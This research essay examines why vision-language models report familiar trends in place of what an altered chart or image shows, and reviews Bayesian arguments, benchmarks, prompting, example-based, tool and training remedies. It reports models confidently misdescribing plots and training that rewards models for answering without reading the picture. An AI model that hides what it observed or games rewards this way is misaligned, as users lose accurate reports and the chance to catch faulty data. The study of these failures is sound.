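Suppose 98% of plots with certain labels fall and 2% rise, and a reader gets the direction right 90% of the time in either case. Out of 1,000 such plots, 20 rise, and the reader sees a rise in 18 of them. The reader also sees a rise in 98 of the 980 that fall, so only 18 of the 116 apparent rises, or about 16%, are real.

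Bayes' rule, which states how evidence should change a probability, gives the same result for any accuracy *a*:

$$P(\text{rises} \mid \text{looks like a rise}) = \frac{0.02\,a}{0.02\,a + 0.98\,(1-a)}$$

| Reader's accuracy | Chance that an apparent rise is real |
|---|---|
| 90% | 16% |
| 95% | 28% |
| 98% | 50% |
| 99% | 67% |
| 99.5% | 80% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

A reader who must name one direction does best to trust the plot if their accuracy is above 98%, the prior probability that a plot shows a fall, and to ignore the plot if their accuracy is below that. At 90% accuracy, a reader who always reports what they see gets 900 of the 1,000 plots right, while one who always answers "falls" gets 980.

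A model that always gives the likelier answer can improve suddenly on these tests just by reading plots more accurately. Suppose its accuracy rises from 97% to 99%. Its score on neutral plots improves by two points, but its score on reversed plots can jump from zero to 99%. Real benchmarks contain priors of different strengths, so the improvement would be more gradual, but it could still look like the rise in bluffbench scores in spring 2026. That rise therefore doesn't show that newer models weigh evidence differently, since they may just read plots better.

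It also follows that blurring the image should bring the error back, even in a model that now passes. Vankadaru and DuTell's results with blurred photographs fit this prediction, because the effects of clarity and prior strength added up on the log-odds scale, as they do in Bayes' rule. But a language model adds up scores for each possible word anyway, so the effects could add up this way even if the model gave the prior far too much weight.

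### Observation, belief and advice

The calculation shows what a reader should believe, but a user who asks "What does this plot show?" wants an observation. The belief and the observation can differ even when the reader has excellent eyesight.

Suppose the real relationship rises in only one of the 20 rising plots, and the other 19 come from faulty data, perhaps because someone reversed a column. When a reader with 99.5% accuracy sees a rise, there is a 20% chance that they misread the plot, a 76% chance that the data are faulty and a 4% chance that the real relationship rises. The reader should therefore say that the plot rises and still believe that the real relationship falls. If the reader reports the usual trend instead, the user won't find out about the likely fault in the data.

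A good answer separates observation, belief and advice. For the altered diamonds data, it might be: "In this plot, price falls as the stones get heavier. Heavier diamonds normally cost more, so there may be an error in the data. I would compare a few rows with the original file." The first sentence is the observation, and the user can rely on it without accepting the model's view of diamonds.

Even the reader with 90% accuracy should mention the apparent rise. A model that always answers "falls" is right about 98% of ordinary plots, but the user learns nothing from its answer about that particular plot. The user may also count the prior twice if the report already includes it. If the reader reports a 16% chance of a rise, and the user treats this as new evidence and applies the same 98% prior again, they will put the chance at 0.4%.

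Mentioning every surprise also produces false alarms, though. Over 1,000 ordinary plots, a reader with 99.5% accuracy would raise about 25 alarms, about 5 of them false, while a reader with 90% accuracy would raise 116, 98 of them false. A weak reader therefore needs a quick way to check a surprise before reporting it. Looking again helps only if the second look can catch the first one's mistakes. If two independent looks at 90% accuracy both showed a rise, the chance that it was real would be 62%, but a model that rereads the same image may well repeat its error. Calculating the correlation from the data is a more independent check.

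Some questions ask what the model believes about the world. Lee and colleagues' question "Which planet has the larger diameter?" could be about the chart or the solar system, and "Jupiter" is a sensible answer if it is about the solar system. The request in bluffbench, "Tell me what you see", is much more clearly about the picture.

### Does poor eyesight excuse the models?

Some of the models that failed seem to have had good reason to trust their priors. Claude Opus 4.5 described 92% of bluffbench's neutral plots correctly. If it was equally accurate about direction, and its prior was 98% against a rise, an apparent rise would be real only 19% of the time.

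But the model's 8% error rate includes every kind of wrong description, such as a missed curve. The error that matters here is confusing a rise with a fall, which is probably much rarer. If only a tenth of the model's errors were of this kind, its accuracy on direction would be 99.2%, and an apparent rise would be real 72% of the time.

GPT-5.2 is a harder case for the defence because it described all the neutral plots correctly but only 33% of the altered famous ones. But its perfect score came from only 39 answers, which is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 91%. A model would need to give about 150 answers without an error for us to be reasonably confident that its accuracy is above 98%. The prior for a famous dataset may also be stronger than 98%, and if it were 99.9%, the model would need an accuracy of 99.9% to outweigh it. So the neutral plots make the defence less plausible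 but don't refute it.

The defence doesn't justify what the models wrote. A reader who sees a rise but concludes that the plot probably falls should sound unsure, yet the models confidently said the plot showed a fall. Imperfect eyesight could justify doubting the observation, but not leaving it out.

The defence also fits poorly with Qwen3-VL-32B's results on the CVLAT. The model's answers favoured the facts over the charts, although it read the anonymised charts correctly more often (73%) than it recalled the facts (63%). If it had relied on each source according to its accuracy, one would expect its answers to favour the charts. These are averages, though, and a model's knowledge may be certain for some facts and missing for others.

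### Do models weigh evidence correctly?

The defence also assumes that models give new evidence roughly the weight that Bayes' rule requires. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested this in text, with evidence that arrives one piece at a time. It used seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which have 3 to 70 billion parameters and are much older than today's best models.

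In the simplest task, a model sees 100 flips of a biased coin and predicts the next flip after each one. The right estimate, for someone who starts with no idea of the bias, is

$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{1 + \text{heads so far}}{2 + \text{flips so far}}$$

After eight heads in ten flips, this gives 75%. The models usually moved their estimates in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often moved too far towards 0% or 100%.

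In another task, the models saw a user's ratings of 50 films with the titles hidden. They had to work out which of four types of user this was and predict the rating of one more film. Samanta and colleagues measured the distance between each model's probabilities and the Bayesian ones on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100. For the type of user, the distance fell from 61 for the smallest Llama model to 45 for the largest. For the predicted rating, it rose from 28 to 53. The larger model was better at working out who the user was, but its predictions were further from what Bayes' rule required. (The Bayesian calculation used more detailed information about each type than the models received, so some distance was unavoidable.)

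Models had a similar problem on a medical task. Even when patients described their symptoms accurately, the models misjudged 54% to 95% of urgent cases, often by calling them emergencies.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models update more consistently with the theorem, but it measured consistency as the correlation between expected and observed changes in probability. A model that made every update twice as large as it should be would still get a perfect score. Larger models could therefore be better at judging which evidence matters more while still overreacting to all of it.

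*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared the beliefs models stated during games with beliefs measured inside the models. In early rounds, the internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the stated ones, though updating got worse as the games went on. This resembles the gap between what a model detects in a plot and what it reports.

Newer models can update their beliefs much better when they reason first. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models used their beliefs to choose experiments, and the way they updated those beliefs lowered their final success rates by at least 30% compared with an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Reasoning narrowed the gap considerably, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal reasoner with reasoning.

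None of these tests set a picture against a strong prior, so they can't show whether the models gave the mtcars prior too much weight. They do show that we can't assume correct weighting, especially from a model that answers without reasoning.

### Charts that mislead

A chart can give a false impression of accurate data, so trusting the picture can also lead to mistakes. In one chart of gun deaths in Florida, the vertical axis increases from top to bottom, so the line drops when deaths rise. A reader who looks only at the shape gets the trend backwards. The models made the same mistake with mtcars, but because they relied on their priors instead of the picture.

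In *The Perils of Chart Deception*, Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on eight deceptive chart designs. For each design, they drew 100 honest charts and a misleading version of each from the same data. The models answered questions, such as how strong a trend was, on a seven-point scale without any hint that a chart might mislead. The researchers counted a design as misleading a model if the model's answers differed significantly between the two versions.

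Inverted axes affected all ten models. Distorted proportions, which make a line look flatter or steeper, affected nine, and bar charts whose axis doesn't start at zero affected seven. Three-dimensional pie charts affected only three. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most robust models. Three designs affected it, and it pointed out the inverted axis in 79% of cases, which none of the open models ever did. The same model scored 9% on bluffbench's altered famous datasets, so a model that usually notices an inverted axis can still miss an unexpected trend.

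Some of the apparent robustness is doubtful. The test results for LLaVA and InternLM on cut-off axes match what we would see if only one answer had changed across the 100 pairs, so these models may have given almost the same answer whatever the chart showed.

*Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2026) mostly used questions that have a right answer. Across 19 models from 2023 and 2024, average accuracy on 143 misleading charts was 26.4%, about the same as the 25.6% expected from guessing. Accuracy on ordinary charts was about 24 points higher. On one set of charts, people's accuracy fell from 80% to 39% when the design was misleading, and the models' fell from 52% to 24%. GPT-5, tested separately, got 56% on the misleading charts and 90% on the ordinary ones.

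Prior knowledge gave the models some protection against misleading charts. They scored 35% on misleading charts from the real world, compared with 24% and 22% on two sets with invented data. Tonglet and colleagues picked out 22 real-world questions that someone could answer from general knowledge. GPT-4o got 77% of them right with the chart and 50% without it. The researchers warn that prior knowledge won't help much in practice, because people often make charts of data too recent for a model to have learned.

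They also compared six defences on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows average accuracy across the three.

| Defence | Misleading charts (%) | Ordinary charts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 54 |
| Warn the model about the specific design flaw | 26 | 55 |
| Add a text description of the axes | 25 | 52 |
| Add a table of the chart's data | 25 | 49 |
| Add both | 26 | 51 |
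| Replace the chart with the table | 42 | 47 |
| Redraw the chart from the table | 32 | 51 |

The model first had to extract the table from the chart. Giving a text-only model this table instead of the chart raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points, but extraction errors lowered accuracy on ordinary charts. Giving models both the table and the chart hardly helped, because they still relied mostly on the image. So these models gave misleading charts too much weight, even when they had better evidence.

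The defence that works best for weak models can make a strong model less accurate. When GPT-5 mini extracted the table and a small text model answered from it, accuracy fell by 9 points on misleading charts and by 20 on ordinary ones, because the small model reasoned less well than GPT-5 mini. Redrawing the charts made little difference.

Because charts can mislead, a conflict with the prior is a reason to check the chart more closely. A reader who expects gun deaths to rise and sees a falling line should check the axis, which is part of the evidence. Answering "deaths rose" from the prior alone would be right if the axis is inverted, but wrong whenever the data really are surprising.

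Lee and colleagues call following the chart and following known facts "descriptive orientations rather than normative judgments", so they don't consider either right in itself. They recommend models that follow the chart for exploring data or finding anomalies. They think models that favour known facts may be safer where misleading charts are a concern, though they didn't test such charts. For high-stakes work, they suggest pairing models with opposite leanings and having a person review strong conflicts.

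That is reasonable advice for choosing between models that give a single answer, which is all the CVLAT allows. But in a free description, a model can report what the chart shows and also say why it might be wrong, so the user gets both, whichever the model favors.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the revision of 18 August 2026 clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both points apply to charts. A user who asks why a rising plot falls is relying on a false premise. A model that often misreads plots should tell the user that it does.

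The February 2025 version of the Model Spec included a principle called "Seek the truth together". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that models should help users make their own best decisions, as a high-integrity assistant would. That favours reporting the observation, since users can't weigh evidence they never hear about. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi lists "Do not lie" and "Express uncertainty" among that version's headings. The second was a guideline, the kind of rule that is easiest to override.

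Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, the model should assert only what it believes to be true, convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and volunteer information that the user would want. The first rule doesn't clearly forbid a prior-driven misreport, because a model that trusts its prior over the plot may in some sense believe that the plot falls. But under the other two rules, a model that detects a rise and still concludes that the plot probably falls would have to admit its doubt and tell the user about the apparent rise.

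## Can instructions, examples or tools correct the error?

The simplest remedy is to tell the model which source to rely on. Lee and colleagues tried this by repeating the CVLAT, their test with charts that contradict known facts, on all 15 of their models with two new prompts. The chart-first prompt told the model to treat the chart as true and ignore any conflict with its prior knowledge. The knowledge-first prompt told it to rely on its prior knowledge if the chart contradicted well-established facts. Only the chart-first prompt is a possible remedy, but the knowledge-first prompt helps to show how far instructions can steer a model.

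### Four responses to the same two prompts

The table gives each model's reliance index, which runs from −1 (facts only) to +1 (chart only). "n.s." means the change from the middle column was not statistically significant.

| Model | Knowledge-first prompt | No instruction | Chart-first prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Moves both ways** | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.50 | +0.67 | +0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.69 | +0.33 | +0.71 |
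| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.35 | +0.31 | +0.41 |
| Gemma 4 26B | −0.08 | +0.21 | +0.55 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.27 | +0.17 | +0.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.06 (n.s.) | +0.12 | +0.30 (n.s.) |
| **Moves towards the chart either way** | | | |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | +0.26 | −0.50 | +0.60 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | −0.04 | −0.36 | +0.38 |
| **Responds only to knowledge-first** | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.54 | +0.25 | +0.19 (n.s.) |
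| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.84 | +0.89 | +0.92 (n.s.) |
| **Responds only to chart-first** | | | |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +0.11 (n.s.) | +0.05 | +0.33 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.11 (n.s.) | −0.11 | +0.23 |
| Grok 4.3 | −0.26 (n.s.) | −0.29 | −0.13 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.52 (n.s.) | −0.34 | +0.08 |
| Grok 4.20 | −0.47 (n.s.) | −0.59 | −0.26 |

Claude Opus 4.7 followed each prompt. It already favoured the chart, and the chart-first prompt strengthened that preference and the knowledge-first prompt reversed it.

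Qwen3-VL-32B moved towards the chart under both prompts, even the one that told it to prefer its own knowledge. The chart-first prompt improved its index by 1.1, more than it improved any other model's.

GPT-5.5 followed the knowledge-first prompt but not the chart-first one. On a question comparing the quarterly revenues of IBM and Facebook, it gave the chart's answer every time when the names were neutral, 97% of the time with the real names and no instruction, and only 29% of the time when told to trust the chart. Poor chart reading therefore doesn't explain the result. Perhaps the prompt's references to real-world knowledge made that knowledge more influential, but the experiment doesn't test this. Gemini 3.1 Pro is in the same group because its index had almost no room to rise.

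Llama 4 Scout responded only to the chart-first prompt, which moved it from favouring the facts to roughly neutral.

The boundaries between these groups are not sharp. Lee and colleagues count Claude Haiku 4.5 among the models that move both ways, although neither of its changes was significant and the knowledge-first prompt shifted its index by only 0.07, compared with 0.19 for Scout.

They conclude that prompts have limited effects that depend on the model, partly because only about a third of the models could be steered in both directions. The results are more encouraging for someone who just wants faithful reports. The chart-first prompt significantly helped 12 of the 15 models and raised the average index from +0.05 to +0.40. But both Grok models still favoured the facts, and chart-reading scores would not have predicted GPT-5.5's response.

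In the knowledge-first results, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most faithful chart reader in the study, became the model that leaned most towards the facts. A company that tells its data-analysis agent to rely on domain expertise might cause a milder version of the same problem.

### Does a longer answer make the model look?

Qwen3-VL-32B's median answer also grew from 7 tokens to 212 under the knowledge-first prompt, and the 235-billion-parameter version's grew from 3 to 136. On one question about economic growth, the 32-billion-parameter model had originally given just a letter. With the knowledge-first prompt, it first described the chart and listed values from it. Lee and colleagues suggest that the instruction to check the chart against known facts made the model use the chart, which it had largely ignored when giving short answers.

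Another of their results fits this explanation. On charts with randomised data, Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy rose from 54% to 79% when it had to explain its answers. Writing also turns part of the picture into text. Once the model writes down a value from the chart, that value is part of the input for every later word. Having the value in text doesn't always correct the error, though, as the contradicted memos in bluffbench showed.

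Lee and colleagues call their evidence suggestive. The knowledge-first prompt applies only if the chart contradicts a fact, so a model has to read the chart before it can follow the instruction, and this condition may matter more than the length of the answer. Qwen3-VL-32B also knew only 63% of the facts, so it often had no fact to prefer over the chart. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model knew no more facts without the instruction, yet it still favoured them over the chart. A direct test would ask for explanations on the CVLAT without mentioning facts.

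### Asking the model to check again

Instructions helped much less on VLMBias, the benchmark of five-legged animals and altered logos. When Vo and colleagues told five models from early 2025 to assume nothing from prior knowledge and answer only from the image, average accuracy rose from 17.1% to 18.9%. Asking the models to double-check their answers instead raised it to 19.8%, an average gain of 2.7 points over the baseline. The gains from double-checking ranged from 0.4 points for o4-mini to 4.3 for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

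A second look is unlikely to help a model that makes the same mistake each time and is confident in its answer. Vo and colleagues ran the whole benchmark five times with o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and each model gave its most frequent answer to a question in 93% of attempts on average. The models answered only 27% of the questions correctly even once in five attempts, yet they rated their confidence at 91% on average.

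The chart-first prompt may have worked better because most of the models in that study could read the charts, whereas the models in VLMBias were also bad at counting. An instruction can change which source a model relies on, but that doesn't help if the model can't count accurately.

### Solved examples

Another approach, called in-context learning, is to show the model solved examples before asking the question. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with 650 ordinary pictures and 510 altered ones, such as a three-legged peacock or a diamond-shaped stop sign. The models had to count an animal's legs, name its colour, name the shape of a traffic sign, or say which way an object faces or where one object is relative to another.

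Each example had a picture, a question and the right answer. The researchers balanced the answers, so a model couldn't improve by copying the most common answer. They also mixed ordinary and altered pictures in roughly equal numbers where possible, and never used the test picture itself as an example.

With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL-235B became 27 percentage points more accurate on altered pictures and 3 points more accurate on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15 points on altered pictures and lost 2 on ordinary ones. The table shows the changes by task.

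| Task | 32B, altered | 32B, ordinary | 235B, altered | 235B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of legs | +32.6 | −7.0 | +29.4 | −6.3 |
| Colour | +15.3 | −3.8 | +18.9 | +2.3 |
| Shape | +12.3 | 0.0 | +15.6 | +0.2 |
| Direction | +21.0 | −0.5 | +39.8 | +3.0 |
| Position | +5.2 | −0.2 | +12.3 | +2.9 |

The task results don't quite match the headline figures. Weighting them by the number of pictures gives average gains on altered pictures of about 18 points for the smaller model and 23 for the larger. The exact gain is therefore uncertain, but every task shows the same pattern.

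Models of roughly 30 billion parameters from five open families (Qwen3-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 4) all improved by 10 to 30 points across ordinary and altered pictures combined. Smaller Qwen3-VL models gained less. With 16 examples, the 8-billion-parameter version became 11.5 points worse at saying which way objects face in altered pictures.

### Could the models see all along?

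The examples also test whether a model could extract the evidence without them. Suppose a model says that a three-legged peacock has two legs, but answers three after seeing a few examples with other animals. The examples don't change the model's weights and contain no information about the peacock picture, so the model could presumably already detect the third leg.

The examples seem to bring out an ability that the model already has, but do little for one that it lacks. Wang and colleagues checked whether examples teach the model to count, using pictures of 8 to 16 simple shapes, where counting is hard but no prior suggests an answer. Examples didn't reliably help, and accuracy fell for some numbers. Among the altered animals, the gains were also smaller when there were four or five legs to count.

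Examples may correct the error by changing what the model expects. After several pictures of strange animals, another one is less unlikely. Suppose a model reads pictures with 90% accuracy and expects 2% of them to be exceptions. By Bayes' rule, it should give an apparent exception only a 16% chance of being real. If the examples lead the model to expect that half of the pictures are exceptions, that chance rises to 90%, even though the model reads the pictures no more accurately than before.

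If this explanation is correct, Wang and colleagues are right that the models could extract the evidence, but the models' earlier reliance on the prior was not necessarily a mistake. Examples would also make the models less accurate in ordinary work, where exceptions are rare. The drop of 6 or 7 points in counting the legs of ordinary animals is what one would expect.

Changed expectations are probably not the full explanation, because another experiment improved accuracy without examples or any other hint that the animals would be strange. Wang and colleagues used an interpretability method to find the parts of a model's image representation that corresponded to the familiar subject, such as "peacock". They then stopped the model from using those parts when it wrote its answer. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy at counting legs rose from 41% to 59%. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen parts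 helped less.

Vo and colleagues had earlier given two models examples and reported little benefit. Wang and colleagues attribute this to using too few examples, with too little variety in the answers. That may be partly right, but the two models also responded very differently. With one four-legged and one five-legged animal as examples, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the altered animals rose from 10% to 25%, while o4-mini's rose only from 0.2% to 2%. o4-mini's reasoning sometimes included doubts that the examples were labelled correctly.

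Vo and colleagues then told the models that the examples had been verified and that the test animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1 reached 61% accuracy, but o4-mini reached only 8%. With the hint, the share of o4-mini's answers that gave the usual number fell from 97% to 13%, but it mostly gave other wrong numbers instead.

### Cropped and enlarged views

Tools might help by making the evidence clearer. Sun and colleagues tested this with PriVE-Tools, an extension of their benchmark of altered objects, logos and brain scans. They supplied ready-made views of the part that mattered, such as a crop or the full picture with an enlarged panel beside it, and didn't let the models choose or operate any tools.

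Crops raised GPT-5's accuracy by 4.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 10.1, and enlarged panels had similar effects. The six open models' accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 points with crops and 3.0 with enlarged panels. One of them, InternVL3.5-38B, gave the expected answer slightly less often with a crop, but its accuracy still fell because more of its answers were unclear or irrelevant.

The kind of picture also made a difference. Across all eight models, crops improved accuracy by 4.4 points for the colour and other features of common objects, and enlarged panels improved it by 5.3 points for brain scans. Neither crops nor enlarged panels helped on average when the question was about a missing part, a number or a logo. This makes sense for counting, because the model still has to count the wings in a larger picture.

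These results may understate how much cropping can help, because the prompts stated the usual fact, such as how many wings birds have, before asking the question. That statement stayed in the prompt even when the crop hid the rest of the animal. But Sun and colleagues already knew where to crop, and a model working alone would first have to find out.

Tools also can't correct the error if the model doesn't use them. In VLMBias, Vo and colleagues found that access to tools such as cropping and zooming raised o4-mini's accuracy by only 1.9 points, to 25.1%. The model used them on just 30% of the questions and usually answered straight away. It was right more often when it spent longer using them.

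Newer models inspect pictures much more readily, but extra inspection doesn't reliably lead to better answers. *VIALS-AA* (2026), published in November by the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, covers 161 tasks with scientific images. Models can run code and inspect the images, and they get credit for a task only if they solve it in all three attempts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59%, although Claude made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task.

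One task asks for the molecular weight of a faint protein spot, which the model has to judge from the spot's height in the image. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the picture once and answered correctly in six turns. Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured positions in pixels, calculated the weight and also answered correctly, in 18 turns. Grok 4.7 took 27 turns and looked at 20 views but chose the wrong range, apparently because it measured the position of the spot's printed label instead of the spot.

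The images in VIALS-AA don't contradict what the models expect, so it can't show whether tools help a model overcome a prior. It also compares different models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 might have done worse if it had inspected the images less.

### What can an analyst use?

The people who ran these experiments knew the right answer and often where in the picture to find it, but an analyst usually knows neither. An analyst who hasn't noticed an oddity can't crop the altered part of a plot or warn the model about it. People who use closed models also can't use methods that change the model's internal computation, such as *FADE*.

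The chart-first prompt is easy to use and helps most models describe the chart, but it also instructs them to ignore conflicts between the chart and what they already know, and an analyst needs to hear about those conflicts. With the altered mtcars data, a model that follows the prompt might not mention that the horsepower column looks wrong.

A better instruction would apply only to the observation and let the model add its doubts afterwards. The memo in bluffbench took much the same approach, but it didn't help with famous datasets. Since the chart-first prompt didn't help GPT-5.5, it makes sense to test any such instruction on the model that will do the work. One simple test is to reverse a column in a familiar dataset, although a model that passes may still miss subtler problems.

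Solved examples are more practical for a company building an analysis agent than for someone checking a single plot. Sixteen or more pictures take up a lot of the model's context and make every request slower and more expensive. The company would also have to decide how many examples should be surprising, because too many could cause false alarms. Wang and colleagues didn't test charts, so it is unclear how well their results would carry over.

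If the data are available, a calculation is a more dependable check than any of these prompts. Software could compute the correlation and show it to the user next to the model's description. For the altered cars, a positive number beside the words "strong negative correlation" would expose the mistake. The user needs to see the number because a model can ignore numbers too, as Zhang and Li's agents often did with the altered gene data.

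The software could also have a second model describe the plot with neutral labels and show that description directly to the user, since the main model might ignore it. The description would cover patterns that a correlation misses, such as the curve in bluffbench's tree data.

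## Can training make models report what they observe?

Unlike prompting, training changes a model's weights, and the effect depends on which answers are rewarded. Suppose a company trains a model on 100 charts, and 97 of them are conventional enough that the model would have guessed the right answer without seeing the chart. A model that always answers from memory gets 97 right, while one that reads every chart but misreads one in ten gets 90. Training that rewards correct answers would therefore favour memory until the model could read charts with more than 97% accuracy.

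The three unconventional charts provide only a weak correction. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the better-than-average ones more likely. If all the answers are wrong, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing from that chart about which answer is right. Suppose the model writes five answers per chart and gives the chart's answer only 2% of the time when that answer conflicts with the prior. All five answers will be wrong on about nine in ten unconventional charts, so the company would get one useful comparison from roughly every 350 charts.

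These numbers are invented, but models can earn rewards without pictures. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on geometry problems, once with the real diagrams and once with a blank grey image in place of each diagram. They then tested both versions with real diagrams. Accuracy started at 17.5% and rose by 23.8 percentage points after training with real diagrams and by 12.5 after training with grey images. In a 7-billion-parameter model, training with grey images produced 78% of the gain from training with real diagrams. Much of the improvement therefore didn't come from learning to use the diagrams. Geometry questions contain a lot of text, so the models may have learned to reason better rather than to rely on facts about the world.

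Longer training made the smaller model worse at one visual skill. Over 400 steps with real diagrams, its accuracy at finding a named point and reading its coordinate fell from 45.5% to about 41%. After those steps, it scored about 44% on the geometry test.

Teaching a model to follow instructions isn't enough to make it report what it observes. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) compared two versions of Llama-3.1-8B on questions about data tables. On unaltered tables, the version trained to follow instructions got 68% right, compared with 5% for the version without that training. But prior knowledge still influenced answers when the tables contained altered facts.

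### Pairs of charts with different answers

One remedy is to show the model two nearly identical charts that need different answers to the same question, so that no single remembered answer fits both. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this idea to build a training method called ChartCF in *Learning More from Less*. They started with about 10,500 synthetic charts and their plotting code. GPT-5 edited only the part of the code that determined the answer, such as a bar's height or a label in the legend. After retries, more than 99% of the edits produced a usable pair, and human reviewers approved 98 of the 100 pairs they inspected.

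GPT-5 mini then rated how similar the two charts in each pair looked, and the researchers kept the 40% of pairs that looked least alike, about 4,000. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 61.4% on CharXiv, the benchmark of scientific figures. Training on the less similar half of all the pairs raised this to 69.3%, but training on the more similar half raised it only to 61.8%. The method therefore works by leaving out the subtlest differences, and it may do little for flaws like those in bluffbench2.

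ChartCF uses preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between a preferred option and a rejected one. In simple form, the loss that training tries to reduce is:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_{\text{preferred}} - g_{\text{rejected}}\,]\big), \qquad g = \log\frac{P_{\text{now}}}{P_{\text{before training}}}$$

Here *g* measures how much more likely the model has become to give an answer since training began. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to the difference.

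Suppose bar A is taller in the original chart and bar B is taller in the edited one. The text version of the loss keeps the original chart fixed and treats "A" as the preferred answer and "B" as the rejected one. The image version keeps the answer "A" fixed and trains the model to make it more likely with the original chart than with the edited one.

Only the image loss distinguishes reading the chart from answering from memory. If the model ignores both charts, and training raises its probability of answering "A" from 40% to 80% whichever chart it receives, the text loss falls from 0.69 to 0.15 with β set to 1, even though the model hasn't learned to read the bars. The image loss stays at 0.69, because "A" has become just as likely with the wrong chart. Bao and colleagues define both losses with the original chart as the one to match, so the text loss alone could reward a general preference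 for the original answers.

They trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on five benchmarks. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | CharXiv | ChartQA | ChartBench | ChartX | ECDBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | +4.8 | +0.3 | +0.4 | −0.1 | +11.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | +7.6 | +4.0 | +1.8 | +5.4 | +13.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | +1.7 | −0.2 | +10.6 | +4.3 | −0.4 |

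On CharXiv, all three models did better than versions trained on 300,000 ordinary chart questions. Training took about 40 minutes on eight processors, and making the pairs cost $427. But part of the gain doesn't depend on the comparisons. When Bao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL in the ordinary way on the 4,000 original charts, its CharXiv score rose by 4.5 points, compared with 7.6 for ChartCF. Adding the edited charts to the ordinary training didn't help, so ChartCF's additional gain seems to come from the comparisons rather than from the extra examples.

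### Rewarding dependence on the picture

Reinforcement learning can also include a direct reward for using the image. *CFPO* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) finds the parts of an image that get unusually high attention from the words in the question. During training, it runs the model a second time with the information from those parts replaced by an average over the whole image. If the model's output hardly changes, the image probably had little influence on it.

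The model gets 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training also favours a large difference between the two runs. For each word, with *r* as its probability in the normal run divided by its probability in the second run, the extra term is:

$$D = r - \log r - 1$$

If a word's probability is the same in both runs, *r* is 1 and *D* is zero. If hiding the details lowers the probability from 60% to 30%, *r* is 2 and *D* is about 0.31. The researchers multiply the term by 0.01 or 0.02 to keep it from outweighing the reward for correct answers.

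The weakness is that *D* also rises when *r* falls below 1, so a model is also rewarded for words that become more likely once the details are hidden. The term therefore favours sensitivity to the picture, whether or not the model reads it correctly. Only the reward for correct answers favours accuracy, and on conventional pictures a model can get that reward by answering from memory.

Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL on about 39,000 questions and tested it on ten benchmarks of everyday pictures and mathematics. With the extra term, average accuracy rose from 53.9% to 55.3% under GRPO and from 55.6% to 58.5% under DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The reported gains of 3 to 6% are relative, so in percentage points they are 1.4 and 2.9. Each training step took about 50% longer with the term.

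In one published example, models were asked how many colours a rainbow flag would have without yellow. Two models trained by other methods relied on a prior that the flag has seven colours and answered six. The CFPO model counted the six colours in the picture and correctly answered five. The researchers chose this example, so it doesn't show how often CFPO corrects such errors.

Other methods grade perception directly. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a second model to check the visual details in a response as well as the final answer. This comes closer to rewarding a faithful report, but if the second model has a prior that fuel economy falls with horsepower, it might approve the same false description of the altered mtcars plot. *Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) added its method to Vision-SR1, an existing method with a perception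 reward, and raised average accuracy on seven general visual benchmarks by 2.1 points.

### Training that makes the picture necessary

Ye and colleagues got a much larger improvement by changing the questions while keeping the same reward. They drew plots with labelled points and asked, for example, for the *x*-coordinate of the lowest point. In a second version of the plot, they moved that point sideways, which changed the answer from −1 to 6. The question gives no clue to the answer, and the untrained model almost never answered correctly without the image.

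They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,880 questions about plots with 8 or 12 points and tested it on plots with 20. Accuracy rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. When they trained with grey images, the model hardly improved, so this time the gain did come from learning with pictures. Like Bao and colleagues, they left the image encoder unchanged, so the same plot produced the same vectors before and after training. The language model got better at using those vectors.

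In one experiment, training improved a model's image reading much less when the model could work out the answer from a text caption. The model earned nearly full rewards during training, but its score when tested with the image alone rose by only 12 points, compared with 32 for a model trained for the same time without captions. A data-analysis agent usually has the code, and often the printed numbers, as well as the plot, so training it on whole analyses might teach it little about reading plots.

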